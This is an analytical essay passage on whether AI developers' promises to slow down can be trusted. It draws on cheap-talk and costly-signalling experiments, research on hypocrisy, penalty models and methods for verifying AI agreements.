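A speaker wants its rival to believe its promise to hold back, whether or not it intends to keep that promise. If the speaker holds back, it gets 4 if the rival does too and 0 if the rival races. If the speaker races, it gets 3 if the rival holds back and 2 if the rival races. The rival therefore learns nothing from the promise. In Aumann's words, such an agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do".

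Talk works better when the speaker has no reason to mislead. If two friends want to meet and one says she is going to the station, she wants the other to believe her only if it is true.

The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin accepted Aumann's logic but still expected talk to help. A developer that expects its rival to believe its promise does best by keeping it, since restraint then yields 4 and racing yields 3. But in the prisoner's dilemma, a developer whose promise is believed still does better by racing. Farrell also thought that Aumann's objection is compelling if the developer decides what to do before it makes the promise, but that if it decides afterwards, the promise may influence its choice.

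### Charness's experiment

Gary Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested these claims on 252 people, nearly all of them students in Barcelona. They played ten rounds, each with a new random partner, and earned about $10 on average. In most sessions, one player in each pair sent the other a written note stating their intended move, and then both chose.

In one version of the game, as in the assurance game used earlier, cooperating was the better choice only if the partner was more than two-thirds likely to cooperate. Without notes, players cooperated 40% of the time, and both players in a pair cooperated 21% of the time. With notes, 112 of 120 senders announced that they would cooperate, and 107 of those 112 did. Their partners cooperated in 104 of the 112 cases. A partner who believed the note was right about 96% of the time, well above the two-thirds threshold.

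The results were similar when cooperating was riskier, but two changes to the experiment made the notes much less useful:

| Version | Senders who announced cooperation | Those senders who cooperated | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance games, note before choice | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| Assurance game, choice before note | 82% | 57% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, note before choice | 79% | 10% | 2% |
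| Assurance games, no notes | | | 16% |

When senders had to choose before writing, some groups of six settled on cooperation and others abandoned it. Overall, 57% of the senders who announced cooperation had chosen it, too few to make it worth believing them in that version of the game. The prisoner's dilemma results rule out the idea that people simply felt bound by what they had written.

Earlier evidence was less encouraging. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing*, let both players send messages at once. Players announced cooperation 81% of the time but cooperated only 42% of the time, up from 19% without messages. When Charness used the same payoffs with a note from one player, both players cooperated 84% of the time. He could not say how much of the difference came from two-way messages, writing on paper or the participants.

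Aumann was therefore wrong that such messages never help, but AI companies may be closer to the versions of the experiment in which messages help least. A company that has already bought the chips for its next model and scheduled the training has made its choice before it speaks. Several rivals also make announcements at once. The experiment also cannot show whether the companies are in an assurance game. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, their promises deserve about as much trust as those of the 79% of senders who announced cooperation and then mostly defected.

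### What an exemption does to belief

A developer's actions can change a rival's beliefs even when its statements can't. Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that its rival is a restrainer, which will hold back if others do, and a 20% chance that it is a racer, which will race regardless. The developer is prepared to hold back, so it expects a restrainer to do the same. Holding back is worthwhile for the developer only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will too.

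The rival then exempts itself from a commitment that it wants others to keep. A restrainer might do this 30% of the time, perhaps because it has a real emergency or a badly written policy. A racer would do it 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the rival is a restrainer is now

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.24 / 0.42 ≈ 57%.

The developer now expects an average of about 2.3 from restraint and about 2.6 from racing, so it races, even though it still thinks its rival is more likely than not to be a restrainer.

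The rival next gives a speech urging everyone to slow down. If restrainers and racers are equally likely to give such a speech, the developer's belief stays at 57%. Then the rival delays a model at a considerable loss to itself, which a restrainer is three times as likely to do as a racer.

| What the rival does | Chance if it is a restrainer | Chance if it is a racer | Belief that it is a restrainer | Better choice for the developer |
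|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | | 80% | Hold back |
| Exempts itself from a commitment | 30% | 90% | 57% | Race |
| Calls on others to slow down | 90% | 90% | 57% | Race |
| Accepts a costly delay | 60% | 20% | 80% | Hold back |

The developer begins with odds of 4 to 1 that its rival intends to show restraint. The exemption divides those odds by 3, the speech leaves them unchanged, and the delay multiplies them by 3, which brings them back to 4 to 1. The delay is a *costly signal*, an act that a party intending to race usually won't imitate because it would lose too much by doing so.

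Claiming an exemption lowers trust only to the extent that racers are more likely than restrainers to claim it, so an exemption that nearly every sincere company would also claim does little harm. If restrainers claimed it 80% of the time instead of 30%, belief that the company is sincere would fall only from 80% to 78%. A company that wants to keep an exemption therefore has reason to describe it clearly in advance and use it only in the circumstances described, because one invented after the fact looks much more like something a racer would do.

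These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured how often sincere and insincere AI companies exempt themselves. Observers may also disagree about the real percentages. A Chinese official who thinks every American company would call for a slowdown while racing will learn nothing from such a call. An employee may learn a good deal from the same call if she thinks only a sincere chief executive would risk annoying investors with it.

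### Why people judge hypocrites harshly

Under Bayes' rule, an exemption is evidence about what a rival will do next. People also resent being misled. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a hypocrite's real offence is false signalling. Someone who condemns cheating implies that they don't cheat, and gets credit for it.

They tested this in five online studies, summarised in the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*. In one, 619 people read about characters discussing wrongdoing such as cheating in an exam or taking performance-enhancing drugs. Readers thought better of a character who condemned the wrongdoing, but only when they did not know how that character behaved. In a second study, condemning an act improved a character's reputation more than claiming not to do it.

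In the third study, 451 people rated characters who did something wrong in private, such as downloading music illegally. Some of the characters had earlier condemned the act, some had denied doing it and some had said nothing. On a scale where higher ratings were better, the hypocrites averaged 32.1, the liars 36.2 and the silent wrongdoers 44.8. Both the hypocrites and the liars were rated clearly lower than the silent wrongdoers, but the small gap between hypocrites and liars is less certain. When the study was repeated with 338 people, the hypocrites averaged 34.6 and the liars 36.1, too close to tell apart.

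The fourth study is the most relevant to safety commitments. Some characters condemned an act but admitted that they sometimes did it themselves. Participants judged these "honest hypocrites" no more harshly than people who did the same thing and said nothing about it. In the fifth study, confessing to a different but equally serious fault did not help; the confession had to correct the false impression created by the condemnation.

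By this account, a developer that skips its tests after denouncing others for doing the same should lose more trust than one that skips them without having criticised anyone. It could avoid the extra loss by admitting, when it criticises others, that it has the same fault, but not by publishing an impressive report on some other risk.

Blame can also help keep promises honest. The University at Buffalo's *New theory explains moral reaction to hypocrisy* (2025) describes a game in which two people like to cooperate, but one may not follow the norm they both profess. If the moral reaction to a false signal is damaging enough, an equilibrium exists in which people signal honestly. If the reaction is too mild, nobody can rely on what others profess. Schaefer, one of the researchers, calls the paper a first step and says experiments should follow.

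Accusations of hypocrisy are not always fair. Research described in London Business School's *What drives disagreement about moral hypocrisy* (2024) found that people are quicker to accuse enemies of hypocrisy and tend to defend allies. *The motivated appeal to hypocrisy* adds that people often make the accusation to reject a message they find threatening. An AI company that doesn't want to slow down can point to a rival's inconsistency, which is easier than answering the rival's argument. Blame does little to keep companies honest if it depends more on whose side a company is on than on what it did.

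### Is it better to weaken a promise openly?

A company that can no longer keep a promise may do better to withdraw it than to leave it in place and ignore it. Williams and Freund defended Anthropic's 2026 revision partly for this reason. The fourth study by Jordan and colleagues, which looked at "honest hypocrites" who admit to doing what they condemn, gives the argument some support.

But *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) found that people also penalise speakers who say lying is sometimes acceptable and behave accordingly. The paper reports six studies with 3,545 participants. According to SPSP, a society of social psychologists, the research shows that hypocrisy hurts a speaker but admitting to moral nuance hurts them more. People seem to prefer someone who claims an absolute principle and breaks it to someone who states a realistic principle and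 keeps it.

The two groups of researchers compared different things. Jordan's honest hypocrites condemned an act and admitted to it, and were judged no worse than people who had kept quiet. Huppert and colleagues studied speakers who declared an exception to a widely shared moral rule. A competitor clause resembles such an exception, since the company says it will hold back only if its rivals do. If the public reacts to companies as these participants reacted to individuals, a company gains by making an unconditional promise on the first page and putting the exception in a footnote.

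A rival deciding whether to hold back wants to predict what the company will do, and has less reason to care how likeable it is. Openness has a lasting advantage for this purpose. If a company always announces when it drops a promise, its silence is evidence that its other promises still hold. That evidence is lost once outsiders catch the company dropping a promise secretly, and they then have to doubt all the others.

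When a company honestly announces that it will no longer pause alone, rivals who believe it will expect less restraint and may decide to race as a result. Revising a commitment openly protects the value of the company's future promises, but it does not replace the promise the company has given up.

### What an insincere promise can still do

A false promise may be useful to other people, which critics of hypocrisy can overlook. The political theorist Jon Elster wrote of the "civilizing force of hypocrisy", meaning that people who must defend themselves in public with principles end up partly constrained by them.

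The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is a famous example. The Soviet Union signed it mainly to secure recognition of Europe's post-war borders, and accepted provisions on human rights that its leaders had little intention of following. Dissidents in Moscow set up a group the next year to monitor compliance, and Charter 77 in Czechoslovakia cited the agreement in its demands. Governments jailed many of the people involved. Even so, the dissidents could demand that their rulers keep a promise, and that demand was harder to dismiss as foreign propaganda.

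Safety commitments can be used in the same way. Altman wrote that competitive pressure should never justify recklessness, and OpenAI's employees and regulators can quote that back at him whether or not he meant it. If companies stopped stating standards for fear of being called hypocrites, their critics would lose this advantage and nobody would be any safer.

Pointing out ethical inconsistencies often fails to change the conduct of the person accused, as London Business School notes, and a rival company gains nothing by quoting a promise to a developer that doesn't care. A court that can enforce the promise has more influence over the developer, and so do skilled employees who can leave. An insincere commitment may therefore do some good at home without persuading a foreign government that it is safe to hold back.

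### Kydd's account of reassurance

The political scientist Andrew Kydd asked how states that distrust each other could learn that they both want peace. His central result, in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), is that costly signals can reassure if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He applied the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev's policies at the end of the Cold War. In December 1988, in one of his best-known gestures, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops without requiring the West to cut its own.

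Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out a version of Kydd's model with two kinds of player. Benign players have assurance-game preferences, and hostile players have prisoner's dilemma preferences. Each player knows its own kind but knows only the probability t that the other is benign. They play two rounds, and the stakes in the first are α times those in the second, so α = 0.5 means that the first round matters half as much.

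A player, benign or hostile, gets 0 when neither player cooperates and −1 when only that player cooperates. A benign player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other player. A hostile player gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploiting the other player.

A hostile player might cooperate in the first round to win the other's trust. This always costs it α, because it gives up 1 point, scaled by α, whatever the other does. Its reward is a chance t of exploiting a benign partner for 2 points in the second round. It therefore has no reason to pretend if

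α ≥ 2t.

A benign player that cooperates in the first round gains α if the other is benign and loses α if the other is hostile, so its expected loss is α(1 − 2t) when t is below one-half. Its reward is a chance t of reaching mutual cooperation, worth 2, in the second round. It is willing to take the risk if

α ≤ 2t / (1 − 2t).

First-round cooperation is fully convincing when the stakes, α, lie between these limits, which are 0.67 and 2 at t = 1/3. Hostile players lose little by faking good intentions when the stakes are smaller, and larger stakes make benign players too afraid to cooperate.

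Kydd's most hopeful claim is that some suitable level of stakes exists however little the players trust each other, because the upper limit is always above the lower one. But the range narrows as trust falls. At t = 0.1, the stakes have to be between 0.2 and 0.25, and a player that misjudged them slightly would either convince nobody or take a risk that wasn't worth it.

This is a reason for AI developers to start with moderate sacrifices and increase them as the other side responds. A two-week wait that loses a company a few per cent of its progress may be small enough that a company intent on racing would accept it too. An indefinite pause might be convincing, but a sincere company that distrusts its rivals won't risk it. Training delays of several weeks and embedded evaluators fall somewhere in between, though nobody knows exactly where the limits are.

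### How well reassurance works with real people

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, mostly undergraduates at Purdue University. The computer paired them at random and made each one benign or hostile by setting their payoffs. Participants knew that the chance of a benign partner was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. The best outcome in the second round was worth $1, and the first-round stakes ranged from 0.2 to 2 times the second-round stakes. Between rounds, participants guessed whether their partner was benign and earned 50 cents if they were right.

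People reacted to the stakes roughly as Kydd predicted. When the first round was worth a fifth of the second, benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves, so cooperating was weak evidence of a player's motives. When it was worth twice as much, they made nearly 85%. Pairs of benign players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

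The players cooperated much less than the model predicted, however. Benign pairs should always have reached mutual cooperation in 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust, but when trust began low, they failed 60% to 80% of the time even at intermediate stakes. In Kydd's theory, players can overcome low initial trust by starting small, but low trust remained a serious obstacle for these players.

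Heads of government have advisers, more time and far more to lose than students playing for a dollar. But the experiment was unusually favourable to reassurance, because players knew the exact odds that their partner was hostile and saw exactly what the partner had done, whereas an AI developer knows neither of these things about a rival.

### Ending cooperation by mistake

When two benign players fail to cooperate, both would have preferred mutual cooperation. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* argues that this also happens between states, because policymakers misjudge an opponent's motives and dismiss its cooperative gestures. The proposed remedies include a series of small agreements that let each side test the other's good faith without risking much.

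Misreading is a particular problem for the grim trigger, in which both sides race forever once either one does. Suppose two developers are holding back, but in every round there is a 5% chance that one of them mistakes an innocent act for defection. The chance that their cooperation survives 20 rounds is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%,

although neither side has ever cheated. If they reacted only to two independent signs of cheating in the same round, each with a 5% chance of being false, the chance would rise to about 95%. The price is that they would catch fewer real cheats, or catch them later.

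A developer that treats every exemption as grounds for racing may start a race by accident. In the earlier example, the developer decided to race although it still thought its rival was probably a restrainer. If it was right, the rival would see the developer racing without having been attacked, and could conclude that the developer had been a racer all along. Asking for an explanation, or slowing down less instead of abandoning restraint, may do less harm. But a milder response is easier to exploit, so it makes most sense when the developer can soon find out what the rival is doing.

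### What verification and penalties change

*Verification* lets an outsider check that a party is keeping a commitment without relying on that party's word. Suppose the developer whose confidence had fallen to 57% can send in an inspector. A restrainer passes the inspection 95% of the time and a racer 20% of the time. If the rival passes, the developer's belief rises to

(0.57 × 0.95) / (0.57 × 0.95 + 0.43 × 0.2) ≈ 86%.

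If the rival fails the inspection, belief drops to about 8%. In this example, a single inspection is therefore more informative than the delay, and it could be repeated every few months. Agreeing to be inspected is also informative, since a rival that is racing has more to hide. After decades of resisting intrusive inspection, the Soviet Union accepted American inspectors at its missile sites in 1987 under the INF Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles.

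Penalties change a developer's incentives. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a developer that races instead of holding back gains 1 point if its rival holds back and 2 points if its rival races. If a breach is detected with probability d and the penalty is F points, the penalty lowers its average payoff from racing by dF.

- If dF is less than 1, racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does.
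- If dF is between 1 and 2, holding back is better against a rival that holds back, so the prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game.
- If dF is more than 2, holding back is better whatever the rival does.

With a detection rate of 25%, the penalty has to exceed 4 points to make mutual restraint stable and 8 points to make trust unnecessary. Doubling the detection rate halves both thresholds. Between them, each developer still needs some confidence in the other. With an expected penalty (dF) of 1.5 points, restraint is the better choice only if the rival is at least 50% likely to hold back. Inspection helps here both by making the penalty more likely and by showing each developer that the other is complying.

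The Anh Han, Tom Lenaerts and colleagues studied penalties for broken safety promises in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022). They modelled a race in which developers can take safe or unsafe approaches and the more successful strategies spread through the population. Punishing all risky development could do harm, because in some conditions the risk was low and society was better off with faster progress. They therefore let developers choose whether to make a binding commitment to safety, and punished only those that broke it. Penalties from other developers or an institution led to socially beneficial outcomes in every short-race scenario they considered.

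A developer can avoid such penalties by refusing to sign, but rivals can learn from its refusal. Suppose a rival is equally likely to be a restrainer or a racer. If there is no penalty for breaking the promise, both kinds sign and nobody learns anything. If there is a real penalty, perhaps 90% of restrainers sign but only 30% of racers. The probability that a rival that signs is a restrainer then rises from 50% to 75%, which is above the two-thirds threshold at which restraint becomes worthwhile. A penalty can therefore help developers identify restrainers before it is ever imposed.

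This model is weaker when applied to frontier AI because it depends on somebody noticing the breach and being willing to punish it. A strategy can spread by imitation through a large population, but there are only a few frontier developers, and punishing one might be expensive for its customers or government.

### Knowing what a rival can do and knowing whether it has cheated

Outsiders may want to know how capable a developer's models are and whether it is keeping its commitments, but evidence about one can be nearly useless for judging the other. A developer may have followed every rule it agreed to or skipped all of its tests, whether it has the best model in the world or is far behind. For example, METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed did not show that Anthropic had broken a promise, because it had never promised a particular speed.

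In the race models described earlier, knowing that a rival is close can tempt a developer to cut back on safety. But developers that can react to each other also need to learn quickly when a rival breaks a safety commitment. An inspector who could report breaches promptly, without revealing how capable anyone's AI was, might give them that information without adding to the temptation.

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem. A country may be willing to prove that an object is a warhead without revealing its design, so American, Russian and international experts developed equipment that takes sensitive measurements behind an *information barrier* and displays only a red or green light. An embedded evaluator could similarly confirm that a company had not started a training run early, without revealing the model's scores or architecture. Everyone would have to trust the evaluator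 as much as the nuclear experts had to trust their equipment, which is difficult if the company being checked chose the evaluator.

How much an inspector has to see depends on how the commitment is written. An inspector can check a limit on computing power by monitoring chips, without running the model. Checking a limit on capability, such as the thresholds Altman and Brockman proposed, requires measuring what the model can do, though the inspector could publish only whether the model was above or below the limit. But better algorithms weaken a limit on computing power over time, so the rule that is easiest to check may not remain the most useful.

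*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check whether states are complying with an agreement. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through protection for whistleblowers. The methods are largely independent, so a state that broke an agreement would have to defeat several at once. If each of three independent methods had a 50% chance of catching a violation, all three would miss it only one time in eight.

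Baker and colleagues focus on projects that use thousands of advanced chips, and warn that many of the necessary technologies have not yet been built or tested against determined opponents. They also want safeguards against abuse, because a system that can monitor everyone's chips would give whoever controlled it a lot of power. Until such a system exists, governments will have to rely more on people, including employees willing to report their own side.

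Even good inspectors can check only what they can find, as Iraq's hidden weapons programme showed. A developer might give evaluators full access to its main data centre while training a model on rented chips abroad. To show that a rival is complying, inspectors therefore need records of where advanced chips are, as well as access to the sites it declares.
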